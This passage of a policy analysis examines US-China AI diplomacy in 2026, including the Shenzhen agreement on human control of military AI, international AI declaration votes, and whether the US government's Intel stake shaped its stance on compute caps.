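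By September 2026, American officials were arguing mainly about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

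Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put its lead at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Inspectors would need that kind of openness. Days later he signed the voluntary White House accord with six technology companies.

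Bessent described the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two governments would exchange methods for testing models before release and warn each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow development.

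### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. This is broader than the 2024 nuclear agreement but less firm. The 2024 commitment appeared in a White House statement and an official Chinese summary. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new one appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

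Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither version of the commitment limits training, so the US government would have lost nothing as a shareholder by accepting both.

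Trump's remarks after the summit are the best direct evidence that money affects his position. He said he was open to "reasonable" rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The government's Intel shares were then worth about $28 billion, less than 3% of $1 trillion, so he must have been thinking mostly of other people's wealth, such as that of private shareholders. This concern resembles the weight a government gives to its citizens' losses in the rule set out earlier, and it would influence a president whose government owned no shares.

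### How investor and non-investor states have voted

| Declaration or vote | Result | Signed or in favour | Refused, against or objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU signed | United States, China, UAE, Saudi Arabia, Britain | None of those invited |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | China, France, India, Japan | United States, Britain |
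| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | China, Russia, American allies in Europe and Asia | United States, Paraguay |
| Russian draft resolution at the UN, November 2026 | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions | Russia and its co-sponsors | United States, EU |

Large stakes do not predict these positions. The United States and China are both investor states, yet they took opposite sides in Paris and on the UN panel. Japan, which has committed more public money than any other government in the earlier comparison, signed in Paris, while Britain, which has invested much less, refused. Paraguay, one of only two countries that voted against the panel, has no known large stake in AI.

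Some of these choices had little to do with AI policy. Ukraine abstained on the panel because it included a Russian expert. The Russian draft of November 2026 also mixed AI with other disputes. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says the draft opposes a monopoly by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access to the technology. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

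A vote for that draft was therefore closer to a vote for spreading AI than for restraining it. European governments with small stakes opposed it alongside the United States. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, the figure in the UN's own announcement. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

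None of the four texts would have restricted any training run, so they are not evidence of which governments would accept a cap. Calls for stronger measures have come from governments and politicians with little or no money at risk. Pope Francis, as head of the Vatican, called in December 2023 for a binding treaty on how countries develop and use AI. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI, but she does not speak for the US government.

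Among investor states, China comes closest to supporting limits. Its UN representative called for restrictions at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, while the American representative opposed global control of AI. But, as in the example above, an equal ceiling would not require China to give up anything at first. China's support for a proportional cut would be much better evidence that an investor state would accept losses.

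### Did the American stake change anything?

The timing gives little support to the idea that buying Intel shares made the US government less cooperative. It refused the Paris statement before it owned the shares and opposed the UN panel after it bought them. It became more willing to talk to China in September 2026, more than a year after buying the stake. The stake could still have made it more resistant to a training cap, but nobody formally proposed one to it before or after the purchase.

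Ideology explains the Trump administration's choice of negotiating partners well. The administration accepted direct talks with Beijing but rejected a UN panel that could only publish research. A government worried only about its shares would have had little reason to reject such a panel. Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "globalist regulation", much as he had opposed the carbon price on shipping.

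Rivalry with China explains the rest of the record about as well. Trump and Bessent both describe AI as a race that the United States has to win, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting in Shenzhen. That rivalry would lead Washington to reject an equal compute cap regardless of who owned the data centres.

The influence of lobbying is harder to assess. Barnett notes one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked the industry's critics. But according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that large laboratories must not be allowed to shape the rules for their own benefit, because that would stop innovation. The administration was therefore suspicious of the leading companies even though it opposed slowing them down. Other companies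 that wanted fewer rules may still have influenced the administration.

The US response to a proportional cut in compute would help show whether rivalry or money better explains a refusal. If inspectors could enforce the cut, the United States would still have five times as much compute as China, so rivalry would be a weaker reason to refuse. If the administration refused anyway and cited the damage to company valuations, money would be the more likely reason. But private investors would hold most of that money, so researchers would still need to find out whether the government's own shares had separately influenced officials.
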